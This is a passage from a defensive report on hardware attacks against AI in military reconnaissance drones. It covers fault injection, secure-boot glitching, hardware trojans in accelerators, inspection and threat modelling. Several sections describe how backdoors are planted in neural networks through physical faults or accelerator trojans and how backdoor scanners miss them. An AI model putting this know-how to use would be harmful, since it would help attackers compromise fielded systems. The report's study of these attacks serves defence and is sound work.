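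Almost all the floating-point networks did no better than guessing after the attack. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights turned into "not a number", a marker for invalid results that spreads to every sum it enters, and others grew to around $10^{38}$. An 8-bit integer must stay between −128 and 127, which limited the harm each damaged weight could do. How much accuracy the 8-bit networks kept depended on which part of them the pulse hit.

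| 8-bit network | Accuracy before | First part hit | Middle part hit | Last part hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

VGG-11 lost no accuracy when the pulse hit the middle of the network, although about 2.5 million bits changed. One layer there takes up about 98 MB, and the pulse altered only around 0.6% of its weights. In the simulated attacks, changing 13 well-chosen bits was enough to ruin a network.

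The first layers did badly in every case because they are small enough to fit inside the 4 MB that one pulse affects, and every later layer depends on them. Small networks are also at a disadvantage because they fill few of these 4 MB parts. The 8-bit ResNet-18 filled three, and YOLOv8 Nano, the detector in Scaleout's drone, would also fill three at about 10.7 MB. The drone's designers therefore shouldn't expect it to be as resilient as VGG-11, although 8-bit weights are still a better choice than floating-point ones. The memory chip in the experiment had no error correction, so the results are more useful for comparing formats than for predicting how a fielded device would fail.

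### Skipping an instruction

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), another French team with members from the same two institutions, attacked the program instead of the weights. They used a microcontroller that sorted pictures of clothes into ten classes. Without any disturbance, it classified 77 of their 100 test images correctly.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and the program works through these filters in a loop. With one electromagnetic pulse, the researchers made the chip skip the instruction that jumps back to the start of the loop, so the layer ended early. Leaving out almost half the filters hardly mattered in simulation. But when the loop ended at the first filters, the chip used values left in its working memory from the previous image and repeated its answer for that image.

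In a device that checks faces at a door, this fault could admit an intruder who follows an authorised person. A drone that has just seen an empty road would report "no vehicle" for only one more image, so the attacker would have to repeat the fault about every 30 milliseconds to keep a truck hidden.

Gaine and colleagues also disturbed the instruction that stores a neuron's bias, the constant the neuron adds to its sum. Depending on the neuron, a single fault lowered accuracy from 77% to 26–41% with the laser and to 35–56% with the electromagnetic pulse. It also pushed the network towards particular answers. When the fault corrupted the first neuron's bias, the network answered "T-shirt" about half the time. In a simulation of another common software library, skipping one instruction made the network answer "T-shirt" for 98 of the 100 images.

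Disturbing ReLU lowered the accuracy less. The laser lowered it to 74%, as the simulation had predicted. The electromagnetic pulse lowered it to 61% because the pulse also forced some positive values to zero, an effect that an evaluator relying on simulation alone would have missed.

### A fault that works as a trigger

Most of these faults make a network less accurate without giving the attacker full control over the wrong answer. Hommes and colleagues gained that control by building a backdoor into the model in advance. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The trigger is normally a pattern in the image, such as a sticker, but in this attack it was a physical fault.

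The attacker first studies a copy of the device to find a fault that reliably changes one intermediate value, for instance from 0 to 127. They then alter the model so that 127 in that position leads to the class they want. They can do this during training, or by editing the weights of a finished model without any training data. The altered model's accuracy stays close to normal unless the attacker triggers the fault, which makes the model assign practically every image to the attacker's class.

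In one test on a microcontroller, 13% of the electromagnetic pulses produced the fault the attacker wanted, and the first success took a median of six tries. Failed tries generally did little to reveal the attack. In some set-ups, voltage glitches succeeded nearly every time.

The researchers tested their models with four published methods for detecting backdoors. When the trigger was in the input image, all four methods detected the backdoor in a digit classifier, and three detected it in a classifier of small colour photographs. When the trigger was in the second convolutional layer, one method detected it in the digit classifier and none detected it in the photograph classifier. The methods mostly search for a suspicious pattern in the image, and a trigger inside the network leaves the image unchanged. When the researchers adapted one method to inject the fault, it found the backdoor but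 also rejected nearly all normal images.

The attack is difficult because the attacker must tamper with the model before delivery and also be close to the chip at the moment of decision. The tampering is necessary because a normal model keeps its accuracy under the same fault. Hommes and colleagues also made the target send a timing signal. A real device would not provide one, but they argue that an attacker could work out the timing from the chip's emissions.

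### A commercial accelerator

The microcontrollers in these experiments are simple chips running small networks. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a commercial AI accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They ran three full-size image classifiers on it and fired single electromagnetic pulses at a sensitive spot on the chip, 256 times for each network.

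| Network | No change | Slightly less accurate | Lasting collapse | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57% | under 1% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |

A collapse is harder to detect than a complete device failure because the stick went on returning answers without any error message. Fewer than 5% of these answers were correct until the researchers reloaded the model. In 12 of the 22 ResNet-50 collapses they examined in detail, the network gave the same answer for every image. A drone with this fault could report "no vehicle" for every image, which would look normal over open country.

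The collapse also occurred in 18% to 29% of trials when the pulse came a second before the network started running. An attacker can therefore corrupt a loaded model while the device is idle, and a check that runs only when the model loads will miss the corruption.

Kučerák and colleagues tested a single stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison. Finding the sensitive spots took about 16,000 exploratory trials. When they fired at 2,750 random positions over the idle chip, only three pulses caused a clear collapse.

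### Attacks outside the laboratory

Equipment has become less of an obstacle for attackers. Gaine and colleagues put the cost of a laser bench at about €100,000 and an electromagnetic one at about €30,000. Breier and colleagues used a converted hobby 3D printer to position their pulse generator. Citing Breier and Hou's 2022 assessment of how practical fault injection is, they list lower equipment cost and the ability to work through the chip's package as advantages of electromagnetic pulses over lasers.

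Access to the chip is much harder to get. Kučerák and colleagues removed the stick's casing, and most of their successful pulses came from a coil less than half a millimetre above the chip. Nobody can do that to a drone in flight, and although an opponent could do it to a captured drone, a wrong answer would no longer affect the mission.

Disturbing a decision is therefore a more realistic threat to equipment that stays in service within an attacker's reach, such as an unattended ground sensor or a vehicle in a repair shop. The same is true of devices already running hostile software that can cause faults through memory or power management. An attacker who captures a drone gains more by targeting its start-up process, because defeating it may allow them to copy the model and prepare attacks on the rest of the fleet.

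### Breaking the start-up to reach the model

Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which each piece of software runs only after an earlier one has verified its digital signature. It depends on a root of trust, the small protected part that makes the first check. An attacker who can make the chip skip that check or get it wrong can load their own software, and can then change a decision without causing a fault during recognition.

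Researchers used voltage glitching to attack the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and presented the attack at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2023. They targeted the main chip's security system, which controls secure boot and verifies all the software loaded afterwards (Keysight, 2024). According to the abstract of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (CCC), they gained full control and could extract code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the one that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

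*Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, showed that the next hardware generation was still vulnerable. The chip reads a root certificate from an external memory and compares its fingerprint with a stored one. The researchers put their own certificate in the external memory and lowered the voltage during the comparison. If the chip wrongly accepted the certificate, it also accepted any software they had signed with it.

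The attack succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, which is under 0.5%. At about 33 attempts per second, this meant a success roughly every six seconds. The researchers tested one chip, after modifying the circuit board, and used a cheap hobbyist microcontroller to control the timing. They found no new protection against the attack compared with the older hardware.

Tesla encrypts its networks' weights, and the decrypted weights never leave a protected memory inside the AI accelerator. The key that decrypts them, however, passes through another processor's memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. The chip's deepest keys seemed safe. Preparing a glitch takes time and skill, but a stolen key decrypts all the weights at once, whereas a side-channel attack takes more work the more weights there are.

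Fault injection is a plausible threat to drones, but the evidence is much weaker than in the Tesla work, which extracted keys and counted successes. The security company IOActive chose the DJI Mavic Pro, a popular commercial drone with signed and encrypted firmware and secure boot. Gonzalez (2023), in *Drone Security and Fault Injection Attacks*, set out to run his own code on it without opening up its chips. IOActive's *Applying Fault Injection to the Firmware Update Process of a Drone* (2023) identifies the firmware update as the step he attacked. UAS Vision's *New Research Shows Potential of Electromagnetic Fault Injection Attacks Against Drones* described the research as ongoing and reported that early results suggested electromagnetic faults can work even for an attacker without inside knowledge of the device. Neither the Tesla attack nor the drone attack changed what a neural network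 recognised.

### Redundancy, checks and sensors

The simplest defence is to compute everything twice and compare the results. On Scaleout's drone, this would double the recognition time from 30 to 60 milliseconds. It would catch a fault that affects one of the two runs, but a corrupted model weight would give the same wrong answer both times. Comparing the results of two separate accelerators would reveal that error, and three accelerators could take a majority vote, but the extra hardware would make the drone heavier, use more power and cost more.

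Designers can also duplicate only the critical operations. Hommes and colleagues protected the copying of image data by adding a random number to each value and subtracting it again, repeating this with a different random number, and comparing the two results. In 500 attempts with single pulses, the check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time and no fault went undetected. Protecting the central multiply-and-add instruction in the same way turns one instruction into ten, which would make the whole network about ten times slower. Scaleout's drone would then need 300 milliseconds to process each image and would fly 6 metres in that time.

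Integrity checks on the weights add much less overhead. RADAR, which Breier and colleagues describe, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and tests it while the network runs. On ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks with about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of extra memory. But a checksum on stored weights cannot detect a skipped instruction or a laser that changes a weight only as the chip reads it.

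Some accelerators, including Intel's stick, do not let users read the weights back. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly testing such a device with an image whose correct answer is known. A drone that ran this test once per second would spend about 3% of its processing time on it, and could fly up to 20 metres with a corrupted model before the next test. The test detects corruption only if it affects the model's answer for that image, so several test images are better than one.

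Other measures add almost no overhead, but each counters only a narrow range of faults. Clearing the working memory between images prevents the network from repeating its previous answer. Gaine and colleagues also found in simulation that resetting values outside a fixed range restored normal accuracy after a bias was corrupted.

Sensors on the chip can detect the disturbance itself, such as a sudden drop in voltage, and stop or restart the computation. They protect the start-up as well as the network. However, the chip's maker has to build them in, and false alarms are a drawback here too.

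Many protections come from safety engineering, where faults are random. A parity bit, for example, records whether the number of ones in a stored value is odd or even. It reveals any single flip but misses two flips in the same value. If each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, an 8-bit weight with its parity bit suffers a double flip about 250,000 times less often than a single one, so parity works very well against random faults. But an attacker who can choose which two bits to flip in a weight can always avoid detection. Even an unaimed pulse does not flip bits independently. Breier and colleagues saw long runs of neighbouring bytes change together.

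An attacker can also target the protection. Hommes and colleagues point out that a second fault, timed to hit the comparison of the two results, would defeat their duplicated calculation. Their equipment recovered too slowly between pulses for them to try this, but they name a commercial pulse generator that is fast enough.

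## What if the hardware was compromised before delivery?

Side-channel attacks and fault injection begin with a finished device. Someone who helps make the device can compromise it earlier by adding a malicious circuit to a chip, swapping the chip for another or hiding a command in its software. The owner's drone is then compromised from the first day, and the attacker may never need to capture it.

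### From design files to firmware

A chip starts as source code that describes how signals move through it. Design software turns this code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout showing where every transistor and wire goes. A rogue employee or someone who intercepts the files between two companies can add a few malicious lines to the source code. An attacker can also tamper with the design software so that it inserts a malicious circuit even when the source code is clean.

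Few companies design a whole chip themselves. They license finished blocks, such as an AI accelerator, from other vendors, who often encrypt the source code. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) count these vendors among the possible attackers and warn that one dishonest party is often enough to compromise the hardware. They add that the standard encryption for such files has known weaknesses, so an outsider could decrypt a block, alter it and encrypt it again.

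The factory receives the chip's layout and can change it before production. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three specialists who kept inventing ways to insert malicious circuits. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

Another company may then seal the chips in their packages. Most packages look alike from outside, so a dishonest packager or dealer can print a false marking on a used, rejected or cheaper chip. During board assembly, someone can fit a substitute part, add a component or leave the debug port open. Firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, is loaded last. It can contain a hidden password or a command that takes effect only in a certain place. On the reconnaissance drone, the flight controller and the camera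 may each have firmware from a different supplier.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which activates it under a certain condition, and a payload, which does the damage. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes payloads that leak data, falsify results or drain the battery.

*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) gives a simple example of a Trojan. The circuit remembers the previous byte on an input and compares it with the current one. If the byte AA (in hexadecimal) comes just before 55, the circuit resets the system, and otherwise it does nothing. Random test data would contain this pair about once in 65,536 steps, so a long test would probably find it. But an eight-byte trigger has $2^{64}$ possible values. At a billion random attempts per second, a tester would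 need about 585 years on average to find the right one, while the attacker only has to send it once.

A trigger can also be a counter. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) modifies FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. The modified tool adds a counter to the network's last layer. In the most damaging setting, the circuit adds a large number to one class's logit from the fifth image onwards, so the network always gives that answer. On a real FPGA board, this cut the accuracy of a ten-class photograph classifier from 84.19% to 10.00%. The trained model was unchanged, and the circuit ran at almost the same speed.

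FINN's own check compares the circuit's output with the original model's. It tests a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the trojan's counter never reaches five. Processing a few images in a row would have exposed this trojan, but an attacker can choose a higher count. At 30 milliseconds per image, a drone takes more than eight hours to process a million images, so a trojan set to that count would get through an ordinary acceptance flight.

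### A clean model on a compromised accelerator

Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder, because the accelerator's maker rarely knows which model the customer will run. Warnecke and colleagues solved this with a trojan that stays dormant until somebody programs it. Once the device is in service, the attacker obtains its model, for instance through a side channel, and works out which weights to replace.

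Their example was a network that recognises traffic signs. They wanted it to mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image, and to work normally otherwise. A trojan has little room to store replacement weights, so they looked for the smallest set of changes:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_{\theta+\delta}(x) = \text{stop} \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\theta+\delta}(x+T) = \text{right of way}$$

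Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\delta$ for the changes and $\|\delta\|_0$ for the number of weights that change. The image $x$ shows a stop sign, and $T$ is the pattern.

Changing two weights was enough in software, but their new values were so large that they caused problems when the weights were quantised to 8 bits. Quantisation divides the range from the smallest weight to the largest into 255 steps. One very large weight widens that range, so nearly all the others round to different values, and the trojan would have had to replace almost the whole layer. The researchers therefore also penalised large changes and accepted having to change a few more weights.

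Researchers built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from the chipmaker Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. The accelerator cannot hold all of a network's weights at once, so it fetches them in batches from external memory. The trojan compares each batch's address with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan passes its own weights to the accelerator's internal memory in place of the originals, and the rest of the calculation proceeds normally.

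Replacing 30 of about 44,000 weights in the last layer made the pattern work 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on normal images stayed around 94%, the same as for the clean 8-bit model. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. The copy of the model in external memory never changed, so a checksum or digital signature on it would still have matched.

The attack requires two operations, one in the supply chain and another on the deployed device or its update channel. In the experiment, the researchers loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden programming interface, which they did not build. The pattern also covered 6.25% of the image. A truck seen from a drone may fill less of the frame than that, so a pattern painted on its roof would have to work at a much smaller size.

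In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. They altered the model so that a few neurons react strongly to a pattern, and designed a circuit that monitors those neurons and changes the logits. The model gives correct answers on any clean chip, so the backdoor scanners they tried did not detect the backdoor. They estimated the circuit's size with design software and did not manufacture it.

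### Demonstrations, counterfeits and suspicion

These experiments show that a trojan can control an AI accelerator, but none involved a trojan found in a product on sale. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in AI accelerators, although they cite reports of backdoors in military-grade FPGAs. A well-designed trojan is hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that accelerators on sale are free of them.

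Counterfeiting takes much less skill. A seller relabels a chip to get a better price and may know nothing about the drone it ends up in. The damage can still be serious, because the substitute may fail in the cold or lack the protected key storage that the designers relied on.

A part's country of origin is weaker evidence of compromise than a confirmed counterfeit. Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026) reports that Drone Federation India, an industry body, identified 689 government tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or components. Army units issued 580 of them. The Indian Express (2026) notes that India has barred its military drone makers from using Chinese parts. The tenders show how much the Army depends on foreign suppliers, but not that anybody tampered with the parts. Indian manufacturers would also gain from a stricter policy on Chinese parts.

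The Tribune's *Army sets up lab to detect Chinese components in drones* reports that China has copied American chip designs almost exactly, but gives no example. A chip's origin is still worth recording because it shows who had the opportunity to tamper with it and which government could put pressure on them. A domestic label gives only limited assurance, because a chip made at home may contain a design block licensed from abroad.

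### What inspection can find

The cheapest check is to compare the part markings and circuit board layout with the manufacturer's documents. This can reveal a crude substitute or an added component, but not a change inside a genuine-looking package.

Firmware is easier to check thoroughly. An inspector reads it from the device, calculates its digital fingerprint and compares that with the fingerprint of an approved version. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the fingerprint. But if the manufacturer hid a command in the approved version, the fingerprints will match, and someone has to analyse the code itself.

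To look inside the chip, an analyst has to remove its layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the netlist from the pictures. This destroys the sample and gives little information about the next chip, which may come from another batch. Even with a complete netlist, the analyst has to recognise a few malicious gates in an unfamiliar design. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice. They accept that states could afford it for some samples, but the effort doesn't scale to many.

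Inspectors can also compare a chip's power use, speed or temperature with those of a trusted sample. In *FINN-Tro*, the circuits drew about 2 watts, and the trojans changed this by no more than 9 milliwatts. Ordinary differences between chips can easily hide such a small change. The comparison also fails if the trojan was in the original design, because the trusted sample then contains it too.

Behavioural testing means running the same model on the accelerator and on a trusted computer and comparing the answers. This is useful for detecting a trojan that affects many images, but testing a hundred thousand ordinary pictures would not expose the traffic-sign trojan unless one contained something close to the pattern. The drone's owner could also save images from real missions and reprocess them on a trusted computer, which might expose an attack afterwards.

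In formal verification, an engineer states a rule, such as "the system resets only when the reset line is active", and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. This doesn't depend on hitting the trigger by chance. For the trojan triggered by the bytes AA and 55, the proof would fail and the software could produce those two bytes as a counterexample. But the engineer has to think of the right rule and needs access to the design. A proof about the design also doesn't cover anything a factory added later, and a dishonest designer can leave the rule out.

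### What AI adds to verification

Researchers now use AI to search designs for trojans, with good results on test sets. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4.1 insert trojans into about 4,000 clean designs, producing more than 17,000 altered versions. They used language models trained on hardware code to convert each design into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these lists.

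The best versions reached an F1 score of 0.99. This score combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, was right 94% of the time when simply asked whether a design contained a trojan, compared with 27% for an older detector that analyses data flow.

These detectors' scores are inflated because about 80% of the designs in the test set contained trojans. A program that raised an alarm for every design would have scored 0.89. Judging by the published figures, the best detectors wrongly flagged roughly 4% of clean designs. At that rate, if only one design in a thousand had a trojan, engineers would investigate about 40 false alarms for each real one.

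The method is more useful for deciding where to look, because it also ranks lines of code by how suspicious they are. The real trojan lines consistently appeared in the top 3% to 5%, so in a block of 10,000 lines, an engineer could start with the top 300 to 500. The method requires the source code, which the buyer of a finished chip rarely has.

Search rules written by people can work better than machine learning. Nader Tehrani and colleagues wrote rules for the ten trojan types in a 2025 contest and applied them to netlists, without needing a trusted chip to compare against. On designs with trojans, the rules scored 2.957 out of 3 on average and clearly beat a language model that the researchers had trained for the same task. They processed all 60 hidden test designs in under a minute. But the researchers had studied examples of the same ten types, so a new type of trojan might well get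 past the rules.

AI can also help find accidental weaknesses. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used it to plan and write tests for one module of Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender was authorised. The remaining request went to an unused address. Other parts of a finished chip may block such requests first, and Hasan and colleagues draw conclusions only about this module. They trust AI-generated findings only when a simulation or formal proof supports them.

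### The Indian Army's AASHVAST laboratories

The Indian Army opened its AASHVAST (Assessment and Analysis of Electronic Systems Hardware for Vulnerabilities and Security Threats) laboratory in Delhi on 14 August 2026 to inspect its drones before use. The Indian Express reported in September that the Army planned at least five more in the following months. Inspection will be mandatory for all Army drones, and the laboratories will eventually check surveillance cameras too.

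The Indian company QuickPay developed the software, which focuses on firmware. According to The Tribune, it works offline and reads a drone's firmware without changing it. It searches for hidden passwords, embedded keys and remote-access tools, and checks whether the drone accepts only updates approved by the manufacturer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Indian drone lab searches military aircraft for swapped components*, adds that inspectors compare parts with their documentation and look more closely when markings or circuit layouts differ.

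The Indian Express reports that about 14 types of vulnerability can be detected, including code that makes a drone fail only at a certain time or place. Firmware analysis could reveal a command meant to run at a distant border, which a test flight over Delhi would never trigger. The Army did not previously check the firmware of the drones it bought, so even a modest detection rate would be an improvement.

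Nobody has yet shown how well the laboratories detect such problems. The press reports give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or independent test, and much of their information comes from QuickPay's director and others involved in the project. The laboratories are also supposed to expose Chinese components sold under another country's name, but the reports do not explain how firmware analysis would establish where a chip was made. One person involved told The Indian Express that an invoice shows only where somebody bought a part, and that there is no way to tell what is inside the silicon. A drone with the traffic-sign trojan in its accelerator would probably pass the firmware inspection, because its firmware and stored model would be genuine.

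## What does hardware threat modelling change when it starts with the design?

Hardware threat modelling gives designers a procedure for looking for weaknesses in a drone before they choose its components, when they can still buy a different processor or put less on the drone that is worth stealing. An inspector who finds the same weakness in the finished drone can reject it or accept the risk, but can rarely change the chip.

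Two public resources cover much of the work of threat modelling. EBIOS Risk Manager is ANSSI's risk analysis method. Campus Cyber's *Plan de tests & analyses de sécurité sur les drones* (2026) adapts it to civil drones. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices.

### From the mission to the attack paths

Designers first describe the mission, because it determines which losses matter. Suppose an army wants 300 reconnaissance drones to watch roads near a front line for two years, and expects to lose 2% of them a month, or about six in the first month. Its designers should treat capture as certain. The mission also determines how long each secret has to last. If the army replaces the neural network every month, an opponent who needs three months to extract the weights gets an outdated model.

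The next step is to list the assets that need protection. EBIOS separates what the owner values, such as correct vehicle reports, from the components that provide it, such as the camera, the flight controller and the AI module. Deciding how detailed to make the list takes judgement. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office on protecting weapons against tampering, describes a programme manager who listed 400 critical technologies in one system. An intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager treated an entire system as a single technology, and the agency split it into about 15.

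Designers then describe each attacker by what they can reach, how long they have and what they know. Someone who finds a crashed drone has plenty of time to steal its secrets. A technician at a repair depot may have only a few minutes, but the drone goes back into service afterwards. A supplier has access before anyone else and knows the component well, but may not know where the drone will fly.

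To find the attack paths, designers compare the device with known attacks. *The EMB3D Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024) explains how users identify the device's properties, such as a debug port, and look up the threats that go with each. Every threat has a maturity rating, from theoretical to observed in real attacks. MITRE's *TID-105*, the entry on using hardware faults to change a program's control flow, notes that the attacker needs physical access and usually a lot of trial and error.

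EMB3D sorts device properties into hardware, system software, application software and networking. It has no category for trained models, so designers may have to extend it to cover threats to a model's weights and logits. Bartlett (2024), writing for the defence company Leonardo, argued more broadly in *Assuring AI in Security- and Safety-Critical Environments* that AI lacked detailed threat-modelling frameworks, so nobody could model threats consistently.

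Designers can also make the opposite mistake and look only at the AI. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, describe an attacker who intercepts a flight controller on its way to the customer, hides a tiny circuit board inside and reseals the case. The implant draws power from the controller and briefly short-circuits the supply at a chosen moment. The attack targets the failsafe, the part of the autopilot that makes a drone return or land when it loses its radio link or runs low on battery. The drone could therefore fail to return or land even if its neural network worked correctly.

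Hsiao and colleagues assumed that an attacker could build such an implant. They tested the voltage glitches with a laboratory tool on a development board running the failsafe code of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The board sent the tool a timing signal. The researchers report that well-timed glitches can suppress or alter the safety response. No drone was flying, so the experiment shows a weakness in the controller's logic but not how reliably an implant would work in the air.

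### A threat model for the reconnaissance drone

Designers rate each path by the harm it would do and the effort it would take. Laboratories score effort numerically, but three levels are enough for a first comparison. The ratings below are a plausible first attempt for the reconnaissance drone. Severity follows Campus Cyber's scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical).

| Attack path | What the owner loses | Severity | Effort | Requirement |
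|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent copies a captured drone's storage | Weights, target classes, recorded detections | 3 | Low | Encrypt storage and close the debug port |
| Opponent glitches a captured drone's start-up | The storage key and everything it decrypts | 3 | Medium | Choose a chip that detects glitches; give each drone its own key |
| Opponent measures a captured drone's emissions | Weights | 3 | High | Accept the risk; replace the model regularly |
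| Intruder at a depot installs altered software | Correct reports on every later flight | 4 | Medium | Secure boot; a debug port that opens only for the owner |
| Compromised supplier adds an implant | The drone, at a moment the attacker chooses | 4 | High | Open and inspect samples from each delivery |
| Attacker steals the key that signs updates | Correct reports across the fleet | 4 | High | Keep the signing key offline; prepare a replacement |
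| Opponent jams radio and satellite navigation | Contact and position | 2 | Low | Recognise vehicles on board; test the response to lost signals |

The first three paths all lead to the weights, and an opponent will normally take the easiest. Masking the network against side-channel attacks would therefore achieve little on a drone with unencrypted storage. Once the designers encrypt the storage, glitching the start-up becomes the easiest path, and they can decide whether blocking it too is worth the cost.

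Giving each drone its own key does not keep the neural network secret once an opponent decrypts one copy, because all 300 drones carry the same network. Separate keys still protect the detections stored on other captured drones, and prevent one stolen key from decrypting updates meant for the rest of the fleet.

Requirements should be specific enough to test, and designers should plan the test when they write the requirement. "The drone resists glitching" is too vague to test. "Unsigned software never starts in 60,000 glitch attempts" is testable, but weaker than it sounds. If all 60,000 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 20,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an opponent making 33 attempts per second, the speed of the Tesla attack, would need about ten minutes on average to succeed.

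A forced wait would make the same weakness much harder to exploit. If the chip paused for ten seconds before each start, 20,000 attempts would take more than two days. But a drone that restarted in flight at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres before its computer began to load. Designers have to weigh this delay against the threat, and they need a processor that can enforce the delay.

After the tests, the owner can have the remaining weaknesses fixed, accept them or reject the drone. The affected paths need re-examining when there is a new neural network, chip revision or supplier, or when a drone is captured. Bartlett also recommends repeating tests regularly because attackers improve.

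Starting threat modelling at the design stage does not guarantee a good result. Campus Cyber's working group did not finish its test plan or apply it to the two consumer drones it had for testing, and it excluded military drones from the start. The method's main benefit is that designers have to write down their assumptions, such as how many drones they expect to lose, so that others can challenge them.

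### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Hahn and colleagues sort protections by how hard they are to introduce. "Foundational" protections need no extra hardware, "intermediate" ones may need a hardware or design change that takes long-term planning, and "leading" ones may exist only as prototypes. For the drone, the protections that depend on hardware need attention first.

**Processor and root of trust.** The choice of processor determines most of the other options. On Nvidia's Jetson modules, the root of trust is code in the boot ROM, memory built into the chip at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, this code checks the signature of the start-up software with keys held in fuses, which are switches that the manufacturer can set only once. Secure boot would stop the depot intruder's altered software from starting.

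The drone's maker can set the fuses on a finished drone, but an error in the boot ROM is usually permanent. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, a 2021 paper, describes such a case on the Tegra X2, the chip in Nvidia's older Jetson TX2 module. Nvidia had left a start-up program for factory testing in the chip and disabled it with fuses. The researchers used a voltage glitch to get past the fuse check, and the chip then ran their code with the highest privileges. They took about eight hours to find the right moment for the glitch. After that, the attack worked in under ten seconds, usually under two.

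The researchers extracted keys that decrypt later parts of the start-up software, and warned that a firmware update could not easily prevent the attack. Nvidia confirmed the weakness and told them that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. NCC Group's *There’s a Hole in Your SoC* reports a similar permanent flaw in a MediaTek chip and notes that its severity depends heavily on the product's threat model, because glitching requires physical access. The flaw is therefore serious for a drone that opponents will capture.

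Secure boot checks software only at startup. It cannot detect an adversarial example, and signed software may still contain mistakes. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes an on-chip monitor that looks for flipped bits while the network runs, but the monitor also depends on the root of trust. An attacker who breaks secure boot can access its settings, and a hardware trojan could bypass the monitor.

**Memory encryption.** Encrypted storage protects the data on a drone that is switched off. Encrypting the working memory also protects data travelling between the processor and separate memory chips. Designers can rarely add this later, because the processor needs suitable circuits to do it without slowing down too much. Memory encryption does not stop side-channel attacks on the processor, which has to decrypt the model's weights before using them. Encryption alone also does not detect changes to the data.

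**Debug access.** Closing the debug port blocks one of the easiest ways into a captured drone. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to such a port can bypass secure boot or quietly change safety limits on motors and other moving parts. But engineers use the port to find out why a drone failed, and Nvidia's *Secure Boot* guide for its newer modules warns that a fuse cannot be reset once it is set. A port that opens only after a cryptographic check is a good compromise if the chip supports one. Fuses also don't remove the risk entirely, since a glitch on the Tegra X2 reopened an entrance that they had closed.

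**Key storage and erasure.** On the Jetson Orin, the main key for protecting other stored keys has to go into a fuse, according to Nvidia's *Security Keys List*. A key in a fuse lets the drone start on its own, but the key is still there after a crash. The list also includes a development key for signing trusted applications, and manufacturers have to replace that key before they ship a product.

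The operator could instead load the key before each flight and have the drone keep it only in working memory. An opponent who recovered the drone with a dead battery would then find an encrypted model and no key. However, a drone that briefly loses power in flight cannot reload its neural network, and an opponent who captures it while it is running may still get the key. The designers have to choose early, because loading the key before each flight affects the ground equipment and the crew's training as well as the chip.

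Nvidia's suggestions for protecting boards that carry the Tegra X2 include tough epoxy resin, metal covers that are hard to remove, and capacitors inside the board to smooth out glitches. These make it harder to reach the power supply lines, but they also add weight, trap heat and complicate repairs. A determined opponent can still move the chip to their own board, which has neither the shielding nor the capacitors.

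Spare computing capacity doesn't stop attacks by itself, but it leaves room to add defences later. For example, the defence by Kurian and colleagues switches between several versions of each layer. In image-processing layers, Google's chip has to compute every version and discard all but one, because its compiler accepts only fixed weights. Suppose the drone must process ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. If it normally takes 30 milliseconds per image, the threefold slowdown that Kurian and colleagues measured on a large classifier would still fit, at 90 milliseconds. The 5.57-fold slowdown of their small digit classifier, with six versions per layer, would bring the time to 167 milliseconds, which is too slow.

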